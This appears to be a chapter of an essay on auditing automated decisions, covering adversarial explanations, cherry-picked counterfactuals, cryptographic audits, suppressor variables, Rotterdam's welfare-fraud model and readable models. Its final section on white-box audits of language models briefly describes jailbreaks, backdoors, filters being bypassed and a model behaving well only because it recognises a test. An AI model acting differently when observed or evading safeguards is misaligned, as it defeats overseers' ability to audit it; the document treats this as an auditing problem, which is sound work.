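*XAudit* bases its query counts on the assumption that the organisation answers truthfully. An organisation that expects people to use its explanation against it has a reason not to answer truthfully.

A lender's explanation for a refusal is evidence of the cause only to the extent that the lender would have written something different if the cause had been different. Suppose that 20 percent of a lender's refusals resulted from the applicant's sex and the other 80 percent from a lack of savings. If the lender always reports the cause correctly, a letter that mentions savings rules out sex. If every letter mentions savings whatever the cause, an auditor who reads one should still put the chance that sex was the cause at 20 percent. Admissions are usually better evidence, because a lender has little reason to make false ones. For example,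 it would gain nothing by falsely telling a 55-year-old that it would have approved him at 50.

### When interests conflict

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a setting adversarial if the people who give and receive an explanation have opposing interests, as a bank and a refused applicant do. A company that builds a skin-cancer detector and the doctors who use it are in a cooperative setting, because both want to find its mistakes. Bordt and colleagues argue that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations don't achieve their purpose in adversarial settings. The argument has five steps:

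1. People want explanations so that they can trust a system, contest a decision or do better next time. A false explanation is no use for any of these.
2. The organisation wants an explanation that nobody can contest. Someone who explains decisions to the same people for years has their trust to lose, but a refused applicant may only ever get one letter.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. One method measures the slope near the applicant, another compares her with a population, and a third looks for a nearby approval. All are reasonable, and they give different answers.
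4. The organisation can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, and an outsider can't prove that the choice was wrong.
5. To check even that an explanation matches the model, an examiner has to query the model. Once she can do that, she can look for discrimination directly and doesn't need the explanation.

The organisation can choose among many explanations for the same decision. On a standard set of German credit records, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. The organisation also chooses the model, which affects the explanations available. When Bordt and colleagues trained two models of similar accuracy (76 and 74 percent) on the credit records, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked on the first model also worked on the second for a typical person. On medical data, two models made the same prediction for 94 percent of patients, but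 their SHAP scores could be quite different even for those patients.

Although a decision has no single true reason, some explanations of it can still be tested. If a lender says "We would have approved you with €5,000 more income", an auditor can check that claim with one query to the model. The lender could still have left out something more important, which that query wouldn't reveal.

Bordt and colleagues also go too far when they call explanations useless to an examiner who can query the model. She is right to design her own tests for discrimination, but European and American law requires lenders to give accurate reasons for their decisions, so she also has to audit the letters that state those reasons. If she ignores the letters, she will not find out whether the reasons are false.

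Even an examiner with the source code and training data could confirm only that the organisation ran SHAP properly, not that SHAP with that reference population was the right choice. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to leave organisations this discretion must forbid such models and require simpler ones that people can read directly. They knew of no research on whether explanations of these simpler models would hold up better in adversarial settings.

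### Comparing many people's explanations

A single applicant can't do much to check her letter, but a union or a newspaper could collect thousands. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many letters an auditor would need. Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with the person's features, the decision and the explanation, but can't submit her own inputs.

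An auditor can treat an explanation as a region plus a simple rule that should hold inside it. For an anchor such as "credit score of 649 or less", the region is everyone with such a score, and the rule is that they all get the same outcome. For LIME, the region is the people close to the applicant, and the rule is the linear model LIME fits there. The auditor looks for other people in the region and counts how often the rule gets their decisions wrong. She then estimates what share of explanations are wrong too often, say for more than 10 percent of the people they cover.

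An auditor can check an explanation against other cases only if the region it covers contains enough people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the *locality* (λ) of a set of explanations as the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region contains 1 percent of applicants, a pool of 1,000 cases should include about ten people to check. If it contains one applicant in a million, the pool will probably include nobody but the applicant herself, and the auditor could not tell whether the lender's explanation was false.

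They proved that the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. She can't always get by with fewer by combining thin evidence from many regions, because for any auditing procedure they can construct a model and a set of explanations for which a few cases per region reveal nothing. With too few cases, her estimate is then wrong at least a third of the time. This is a worst case, but it doesn't depend on unusual data or complicated explanations. They also give a procedure that very probably succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ, so their estimate of how many she needs is about right.

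With many features, λ can become tiny. In their example, people's features place them on one of three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives the middle sphere a different outcome from the other two. A linear rule makes a flat cut, so it fits a curved boundary only over a small patch. For someone on the outer sphere, any linear explanation of a ball-shaped region is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in it or covers at most this share of the population:

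3^(1 − d)

Here d is the number of features. The limit is one person in 81 with five features, one in 19,683 with ten, and one in about 1.16 billion with 20. With 20 features, the auditor would therefore need more letters than any lender has customers.

Real applicants' data isn't distributed on a sphere, and some explanations cover far more people. The anchors method searches for rules with wide coverage, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think auditors can check anchors on tabular data with few features. SHAP falls outside their framework because a list of Shapley values doesn't specify a region or a rule. An auditor therefore can't check a pool of letters this way if they contain only SHAP scores. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is honest, since a rule can match the model throughout its region and still omit the fact that matters.

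They conclude that a group of users can never guarantee that a provider's explanations are trustworthy, and that the only solution is an outside auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data. Their theorems also support a more modest demand, for black-box access to the model. The auditor runs short of cases because she has to wait for people who happen to fall inside a region. With black-box access she can invent as many cases as she likes, provided she knows what realistic applicants in that region look like.

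### Choosing among true explanations

A lender can mislead an applicant with a true explanation. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine that Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. Bob's stated policy is to prefer explanations that change fewer features, so he should have given her the one that changes only her sex.

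They define cherry-picking relative to the provider's own procedure, which consists of its models, its search methods and a rule for ranking the results. For a person x, the procedure produces a set of candidate counterfactuals. A reported counterfactual e counts as cherry-picked if

rankₓ(e) > 1

In other words, the provider's real ranking rule put another candidate first. The definition doesn't cover a lender whose rule excludes sex from the start, even though that rule would hide the same discrimination.

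Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor could detect cherry-picking by a simulated provider, using census records and an income-prediction model. For each person, the provider ran a program that searches for counterfactuals ten times with different random seeds, and avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had the model, the program, the seeds and the ranking rule that the provider claimed to use, so she could rerun everything.

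Whether the auditor found discrepancies depended on which rule the provider claimed to follow. When it claimed to report the closest counterfactual, she checked the counterfactuals for ten people and found that some weren't the closest. She found no discrepancies for the same ten people when the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, a rule under which many candidates tied. She would have found eight among the first 100 people.

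Without the random seeds, an auditor has to work out whether an odd result reflects selection or chance. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs on 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other couldn't change the sensitive ones. A perfect search would never find smaller changes with fewer options, but in 25 of the pairs the restricted run changed fewer features on average. The program stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so chance can affect the results as much as the restriction does.

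An auditor who has only the explanations can do even less. Hinns and colleagues proved that such an auditor can't detect cherry-picking if the provider might have used any model and any explanation method. Knowing the type of model helps a little. In a linear model, for example, extra income moves everyone's score in the same direction. If a lender claims to use a linear model but tells women that they needed to earn more than €50,000 and men that they needed to earn less than €50,000, its explanations can't all have come from that model.

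Rerunning the stated procedure and getting the same explanation shows only that the procedure could have produced it. The provider may have first tried other seeds, settings or ranking rules and not disclosed them. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that organisations can also make explanation tools misrepresent a model.

### Remedies and what they leave on trust

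An auditor can run the explanation method herself, choosing the method, the settings and the reference population, so that the organisation supplies only the model's outputs. She still has to trust that the organisation gives her the same outputs it would give its customers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that organisations can usually tell when a regulator is auditing them.

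As a safeguard, the auditor can include some people whose real decisions she already knows. If the organisation alters 5 percent of its answers at random, 50 such cases give her about a 92 percent chance of catching it. If it alters 1 percent, her chance is about 40 percent. Both figures assume that the organisation can't recognise the cases she knows.

Godinot and colleagues propose a method that makes cheating easier to detect by forcing a dishonest organisation to alter more answers. The organisation must process many more cases than the auditor will use, and a cryptographic technique lets her retrieve the answers she wants without revealing which ones they are. The method doesn't prove that the answers came from the model the organisation uses for its customers.

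Another remedy is to fix the method and its settings in advance. Hinns and colleagues want providers to disclose every setting and seed, and to limit searches by the number of steps instead of by time, because a faster computer completes more steps in the same time. They also recommend that a policy determine the seeds and that sectors such as banking agree on common standards. A standard that allows more than one method still lets a provider choose between results. Regulation B's commentary, for example, accepts either of two averages as the comparison, so a lender could calculate its principal reasons both ways and report the version it prefers. Even under a strict standard, the lender chooses the model, and someone has to rerun the procedure to confirm that the lender followed it.

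Affected people could also ask their own what-if questions, as Huang and Grote propose. A rejected job applicant could then ask about her race and sex, even if the employer would rather discuss other factors. Huang and Grote think this protects her better than requiring the employer to disclose its main reason, because her race could have changed the outcome without being the main reason.

She also knows things about herself that the employer doesn't, but may not realise which of them matter. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient who can't think what might be causing a headache until a doctor asks the right questions, so they want case workers to help her. A summary of the features the model generally relies on could also help her decide what to ask. She could start with her strongest suspicion, or spread her questions across different parts of her life. Either way, the answers come from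 the employer's computer, and she has to trust that it is running the model that rejected her.

Cryptographic proofs can remove some of that trust. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system that lets a bank prove it computed a LIME explanation correctly without revealing its model's weights. It works in four steps:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them.
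2. The customer submits her data and a random number. The system combines her number with one that the bank committed to earlier, and the result determines which altered inputs LIME uses.
3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed weights and followed the agreed procedure.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof.

The bank therefore can't use one model to decide and another to explain. It also can't rerun LIME with different random samples until it likes the result, because it doesn't control the customer's number.

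The researchers tested ExpProof on neural networks with two layers of 16 units each and between 14 and 23 input features. Producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. If an applicant is far from the decision boundary, inputs similar to theirs may all get the same outcome, so LIME has no difference in outcomes to explain. A variant that first finds the boundary and explains the model there took nearly five minutes per proof. These networks are tiny, so the times are a poor guide to larger ones.

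A valid proof doesn't make the explanation faithful. LIME can mislead even when an honest bank runs it correctly, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the bank may have built the model to look harmless. Ruling that out would take a separate proof of how the bank trained the model. Customers also have to make sure that the bank gave them all the same commitment and that nobody on its staff changed the decision afterwards. The bank could also supply a valid proof based on wrong data, such as an incorrect debt-to-income ratio in a case like Aisha's mortgage.

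## Why reading the weights rarely explains a decision

ExpProof lets a bank keep its model's weights secret. An auditor who had the weights wouldn't need to rely on the bank's explanation, because the weights determine the model's output for every input. But she would still have to work out what they mean for one applicant, which can be difficult even with the simplest models.

### Large weights on irrelevant features

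In a linear model, each feature has one weight, and it is tempting to treat the features with the largest weights as the ones most closely related to the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers against this with a simple example. One sensor records the brain signal of interest, s, plus noise from the heartbeat, d. Another sensor records only the heartbeat:

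x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The best predictor of s is x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise completely. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two sensors look equally important, although x₂ contains no information about s. A feature like x₂, which improves a prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature, is a suppressor variable.

A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, a classifier distinguishes two mental states using two sensors, whose correlations with the right answer are 0.83 and 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

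The same thing can happen with a feature that auditors care about. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a medical model that subtracts a different baseline for each sex. Suppose a blood marker is 20 in healthy women and 30 in healthy men, and a disease that is equally common in both sexes adds 5. The best rule subtracts 10 from every man's result and diagnoses the disease above 22.5. An auditor who saw a weight of −10 on being male might wrongly conclude that men are less likely to have the disease, or that the model underdiagnoses them. Without that weight, any cut-off low enough to catch a sick woman, whose result is 25, would also flag every healthy man.

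The weight does correctly describe the model, which really does use sex. The mistake is to infer from it that sex is related to the disease. Haufe and colleagues offer a way to answer that separate question for linear models, by calculating how strongly each feature varies together with the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

For the two sensors, this formula gives x₂ a value of zero, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gets the same result for a similar example. But an auditor checking for forbidden features shouldn't use it, because it can miss a feature the model uses. In the blood-marker example, the model uses sex, but the formula gives sex a value of zero because the model's average output is the same for men and women.

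Feature attributions have the same problem. The SHAP formula for linear models multiplies each weight by the difference between the person's value and the average, so the heartbeat sensor gets a nonzero score whenever the heartbeat differs from its average. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that suppressors affect other common explanation methods too.

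The size of a weight also depends on the units of measurement. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used this model of apartment prices in New York:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The weight on bathrooms is 350 times the weight on floor space. But for a 925-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, floor space adds $925,000 to the predicted price and the bathroom adds $350,000. Measuring floor space in square metres would multiply its weight by almost 11 without changing any prediction.

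Correlated features also make individual weights hard to interpret. A version of this model with eight features gave the total number of rooms a negative weight. This weight compensates for overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which are correlated with the number of rooms and have their own weights, so it doesn't mean that buyers dislike rooms.

If two features always move together exactly, the weights can be almost anything. Suppose a lender's model uses both annual income, a, and monthly income, m, where a is always 12m. These three formulas give every real applicant the same score:

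- a
- 0.5a + 6m
- 2a − 12m

In the last one, monthly income seems to count against the applicant. An auditor would have to change both incomes together to discover that earning more always helps.

### Different weights, same decisions

The toy lender's rules A and B differ only in the weight on income, which is 2 in one rule and 1 in the other. That difference changes the decision for two of the eight kinds of applicant. But changing most of the weights can leave every decision the same.

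A neural network consists of units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. The lender could use a network with one hidden unit, meaning a unit between the inputs and the output:

- The hidden unit outputs 1 when R + S exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- The lender approves when I plus the hidden unit's output exceeds 1.5.

The hidden unit detects whether the applicant has a clean payment record, savings or both. The network therefore approves people who have an adequate income and at least one of these, which is rule A. But every weight in the network is 1, as in rule B, so an auditor who compared the weights without working through the calculation would wrongly match the network to rule B.

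Larger networks have a huge number of equivalent versions. Take a layer of ten units that use the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1 and changes sign when its input does. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, makes no difference to the network's output. Neither does reversing the sign of every weight going into a unit and every weight coming out, because the two reversals cancel. There are 10! ways to order the units and 2¹⁰ ways to choose their signs:

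10! × 2¹⁰ = 3,628,800 × 1,024 = 3,715,891,200

About 3.7 billion different settings of a network's weights can all produce the same decisions. If a developer trained the same network twice, every weight could differ even if both versions made the same decision about each applicant.

Single weights and units are also hard to interpret because networks usually spread information across many units, which researchers call distributed representation. Suppose one hidden unit computes R + S, where R is the payment record and S is savings, another computes R − S, and the output adds them together. The result is 2R, so savings have no effect on the decision, even though they have a nonzero weight in both units. An auditor who looked only for nonzero weights would wrongly conclude that savings matter. Neither unit represents the payment record alone. In a large trained network, something like "this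 applicant is short of money" may correspond to a pattern across thousands of units, each of which takes part in many other patterns. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text work with these patterns instead of individual weights.

Size alone makes large models unreadable. Reading 100 billion weights at one per second would take about 3,200 years. People have trouble with far smaller models too. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested 1,000 people on models that researchers usually consider easy to interpret. Participants had to work out a model's output for a given input, or how the output would change if the input changed slightly. They became less accurate as the number of operations increased.

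### Simple questions about networks

A computer can read weights much faster than a person, so an auditor might have a program answer her questions. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how much computation this takes, assuming that the program has the whole model and that all features are yes/no. In the table, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists.

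| Question | Linear model | Single decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Fast | Hard | Harder still |
| How many possible applicants with these features would the model approve? | Hard | Fast | Hard |

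To find the smallest change that would reverse a linear model's decision, a program can rank the features by how far changing each one would push the total towards the other outcome, then change them in that order until the outcome reverses. With a decision tree, the program works back from the end points to the first question, recording at each step how many features would have to change.

No such shortcut exists for networks in general. Barceló and colleagues show that a network can reproduce any logical formula made from "and", "or" and "not". A fast method for checking whether certain facts guarantee a network's decision would therefore also solve a large class of logic problems for which researchers have found no fast method in decades. Most of these questions are hard to answer even for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that the smallest-change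 question is harder to answer for deeper networks, for example those with 36 layers rather than 6.

The other columns show that some questions about simple models are still hard to answer. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree's output is hard, and so is counting exactly how many applicants a linear model would approve. The count for a linear model is easy to estimate closely, which isn't true for networks. The results for trees apply only to a single tree, not to a sum of 500 trees like Rotterdam's model.

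These are worst-case results, so a program may still answer the same questions quickly for a particular network. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that a model is easy for people to understand whenever a computer can answer questions about it quickly. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends their approach from single decisions to whole models. Even with every weight, an auditor may not be able to answer a precise question such as "What is the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision?"

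### Do visible weights help people catch mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they can see a model's weights. Across four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. In the first three experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model had two features or eight. The predictions were the same or nearly the same in every version, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

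The 1,250 participants in the first experiment practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict and then estimated the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. This made their estimates less accurate, because people did worse than the model alone on ordinary apartments.

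The last two apartments were meant to expose a mistake. One was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom however few bedrooms there are, so it priced this one at $1,516,000, which was far too high. People who saw the weights gave estimates closer to that price than people who didn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for about $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. People with a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one.

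A repeat with 750 participants and lower prices gave much the same results. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers suspected that all the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the unusual apartments. In a fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting mistakes if they got no warning, but it made no significant difference if they did.

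These participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so the results may not apply to a trained auditor. The results are more relevant to a caseworker who sees a risk score and has to decide whether to overrule it. Showing her the weights might make her less likely to notice something odd about the case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest having people make their own judgement first and showing the weights only on request.

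The researchers themselves could see from the weights that the model would overprice extra bathrooms, which helped them design the apartments that exposed the mistake. An auditor could likewise use the weights of a small linear model to choose unusual cases, then run the model on them.

### How journalists took Rotterdam's model apart

Investigators rarely get as much of a model as Lighthouse Reports got from Rotterdam. Its journalists had made more than 100 requests for information in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). They had the model file, source code, training data, performance tests and the city's handbook for data scientists, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues. They did not receive the labels that recorded which people had committed fraud.

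They could have printed out all 500 trees and followed one welfare recipient through them by answering up to 4,500 questions and adding up 500 numbers. The total would have been her score, which they could already get by running the model. It would not have shown which facts about her were responsible for the score, because a question about sex, for instance, can appear in many trees, and its effect in each depends on the answers to the other questions.

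So they learned what the model did mainly by running it. They changed the other variables as they had changed sex, and also changed several at once. They counted a person as flagged if her score would have been in the top 10 percent of the original training data.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone a woman, or everyone a man | Women 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
| Poor Dutch, or good Dutch | About 2.2 times as likely with poor Dutch |
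| A mother with money problems, or a man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times as likely for the mother |
| A migrant mother, or a single Dutch man | More than 5 times as likely for the mother |

These tests also showed why no single number could describe the effect of being a woman. It raised the average score by 0.022 for people without children and by 0.018 for people with children. In the unaltered data, women's scores were only about 0.01 higher than men's, because other differences between the women and men partly offset the effect. WIRED, which investigated the model with Lighthouse Reports, also attributes the findings to "reconstructing the system and testing how it works".

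Reading the code still helped the journalists. From the code and the data, they found more than 130 rules about which values can occur together, which they used to avoid testing people who couldn't exist. For example, somebody with two children must also count as a parent. The code also contained a script for checking whether the model flagged certain groups too often. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script, a fact the journalists could not have discovered by running the model.

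*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that the city could have identified the model's biases before using it, by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. That is plausible for some variables, such as the roughly 20 that measured language and those based on caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. People can object to these without running the model. But a list of variables doesn't show which ones matter. Someone reading this one might easily have worried about whether a person was single, which had little effect, and overlooked how many days their current or last relationship had lasted, which had a larger effect.

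### What the weights leave out

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that automated decisions are fair. The code is especially uninformative in machine learning because it contains the learning method, not the rule that the method produced. EU law makes it difficult for authorities to obtain source code, and if this argument is right, they might learn little from it. The weights contain the rule, but they don't show where it came from or how the organisation used it.

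An auditor can't tell from the weights how much evidence supports them. Age was the most important variable in Rotterdam's model, and being young raised people's scores. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. The questions about age in the trees would look much the same with either sample.

The way the city chose people for the training data could also have created false patterns. Some people entered the data through random checks, some through anonymous tips and some because the city had investigated a particular group. Suppose that investigators find a violation in 60 percent of cases that start with a tip and 20 percent of the others. If half of the women in the data came from tips but only a fifth of the men, the violation rate would be 40 percent for women and 28 percent for men. A model trained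 on these data could learn that women are riskier, even if women and men in the city broke the rules equally often. An auditor could not tell from the model's weights whether the difference was real.

The weights also don't show what the score is supposed to measure. Rotterdam told the journalists that it wanted to discover quickly when people's circumstances had changed, so that it could correct their benefits. That is quite different from finding people who cheat, but a model trained on the same labels would have the same weights for either aim.

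The threshold can matter as much as the weights. If the lender keeps rule A's weights and raises the threshold from 2.5 to 3.5, it approves only people with all three good marks, which is rule B.

Finally, the weights don't show what people did with the score. Some people whom Rotterdam's model flagged only had to send in documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. The city also picked people by other methods, and publishing every weight would not have told citizens whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city stopped using the model in 2021 after outside auditors found, among other problems, that citizens couldn't tell whether they had been flagged by it, according to the story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

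Kroll and colleagues raise the same problem about people chosen for tax audits or airport searches, who may wonder whether they were chosen under the published rule or on an official's whim. They propose designing systems from the start so that the operator can prove it applied the announced rule in every case, partly with the kind of cryptographic commitments and proofs that ExpProof uses. This would show that the organisation had followed its rule, but not that the rule was a good one. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes. In Rotterdam, for example, proof that the city had scored everyone with the same 500 trees would not have helped someone whose score was high because of whom the city had investigated before.

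### Models simple enough to read

Rotterdam used a model too complicated for anyone to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations shouldn't use such models for important decisions. A model that people can read doesn't need a separate explanation, and an explanation of a complicated model can't match it perfectly. If it did, the organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the person reading it doesn't know which.

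Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret program for predicting reoffending, which uses more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a model that fits in four lines:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
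- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. An auditor can see that the short model uses sex and which defendants' predictions depend on it, and a defendant can check her own prediction. The short model is also less vulnerable to typing errors. If each entry has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one error, and a form with three entries has a 3 percent chance.

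CORELS finds such models by minimising the share of training cases that the model gets wrong plus a penalty for length:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

When λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Searching every possible list of rules would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to eliminate most of them. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

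Rudin argues that, contrary to a common objection, readable models are often no less accurate than others on structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of missed payments. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, they found that algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. They gained more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

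Rudin's argument is strongest for the kinds of decisions that most audits of credit and welfare systems cover. In Rotterdam's own tests, the city's 315-variable model was only 50 percent more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. A short list of rules might well have matched that accuracy, and the city would have had to defend each rule in public.

The evidence against reading weights weakens Rudin's argument for readable models less than it seems to. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* cites Rudin's work as an example of the belief that linear models are easy to interpret, and says that suppressors refute it. Suppressors do refute the idea that a weight shows how a feature is related to the outcome, but Rudin's central claim is that a readable model shows what it computes, and the weight on a suppressor does that correctly. The apartment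 experiments are a more serious problem for Rudin, because seeing the weights made people worse at noticing the model's mistakes even though it had only two features and was about as simple as a useful model can be. This result is a reason to test how caseworkers use a readable model, but not a reason to withhold the model from auditors.

A readable model can still be a bad one. The four lines above predict arrest, not crime, so if the police arrest some people more readily than others for the same behaviour, the model's predictions will reflect that difference. Readable models also take more work to build. Developers have to know the subject well enough to choose meaningful features, and the search for a short, accurate model can be very slow. Companies have little reason to build them, since they can't easily charge for a rule that anyone can copy.

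Rudin therefore suggests a law against using an unreadable model for certain important decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. Even under the weaker rule, an auditor could see how much accuracy the organisation gained by using an unreadable model, which she usually can't. If the gain were only 1 percent, the organisation would find it hard to justify using that model.

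The argument is much weaker for images and text, where the raw features are pixels and word fragments that mean little individually. Rudin thinks developers can make some image models partly readable without losing accuracy, for example by having them compare a new case with known ones. But no short list of rules can hold a conversation or write a program, so an investigator who wants to know why a language model did something harmful can't ask for a readable model that does the same job.

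## What access to a model's internals adds to an audit

An investigator can compute with a language model's weights even if she can't interpret them. When the model processes a prompt, each of its units produces a number, called an activation. With white-box access, the investigator can record these activations, or change them partway through and see how the output changes. She can also calculate gradients with respect to the inputs and the activations.

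These computations answer different questions, as a tiny network shows. Suppose again that one hidden unit computes R + S and another computes R − S, where R is an applicant's payment record and S is her savings, and that the output adds the two units to give 2R. We can write the internal activity as a sum of two patterns:

(R + S, R − S) = R × (1, 1) + S × (1, −1)

For an applicant with a clean record and savings, the activity is (2, 0) and the output is 2. An investigator could do three things with it:

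- Read the activity. She finds the savings pattern, (1, −1), as well as the payment-record pattern, (1, 1).
- Calculate gradients. The output has a gradient of 2 for the payment record and 0 for savings.
- Intervene. Removing the savings pattern leaves (1, 1), and the output is still 2. Removing the payment-record pattern leaves (1, −1), and the output falls to 0.

The reading correctly shows that the network contains information about her savings, but it gives the false impression that they affected the result. The gradients and the interventions show that her savings had no effect on it.

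The investigator could have learned the same thing with black-box access, by changing the applicant's savings and running the model again. White-box access matters more when she can't make the change she wants in the input. For example, if she suspects that a language model behaved well only because it recognised a test, there may be no phrase in the prompt she can delete to check.

### The argument for white-box access

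Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access can't support a rigorous audit, partly because auditors can't try every input. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and backdoors (harmful behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off). With gradients, a program can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of trying changes blindly.

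Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a response. Suppose a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison. The model may have declined, or a separate filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. If only the filter prevents the answer, anyone who gets past the filter will receive it. An auditor who can test the model without the filter will find out whether the model declines on its own.

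An auditor who can train the model further can look for abilities it doesn't normally show. If a little extra training makes the model give dangerous instructions, it probably had most of the knowledge already, and anyone who obtained the weights could bring out that knowledge the same way.

Casper and colleagues list which techniques each level of access allows:

| What the auditor wants to do | Least access she needs |
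|---|---|
| Run test questions or write hostile prompts | Black-box |
| Guide a search using the probabilities of possible next words | Grey-box |
| Calculate gradients, read or change internal activity, or train the model further | "De facto" white-box |
| Copy the weights | Full white-box |
| Examine training data, source code and the developer's methods | Outside-the-box |

An auditor with "de facto" white-box access therefore loses very little by not being able to copy the weights.

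Testing only outputs has advantages too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the same tests work on any kind of model and pose fewer risks to the developer. Google went further when lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

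The argument for access shows that more access makes more techniques possible, but not that auditors who use those techniques reach more accurate conclusions. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) accepts the case for access but argues that access isn't yet usable evidence, because someone still has to connect the internal information to a particular claim in a form that a reviewer can check.

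### Turning internal activity into text

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks internal activity down into patterns, as we did by hand for the two-unit network. It is a separate network that researchers train on activity recorded from the model they are studying. It approximates the activity, a, as a sum:

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a pattern, and each f, which can't be negative, measures how strongly that pattern is present. In the standard version, training minimises

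‖a − â‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises using many patterns at once, so only a few of the available patterns are active at any moment. Somebody, usually another language model, then looks at the texts in which a pattern is strongest and gives it a label, such as "AI regulation". (Researchers call these patterns features, but they aren't inputs like income.)

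The label given to a pattern is a guess, and the pattern itself may not be stable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists instability across random seeds among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Two analysts who follow the same procedure with different random seeds can therefore find different sets of patterns in the same model.

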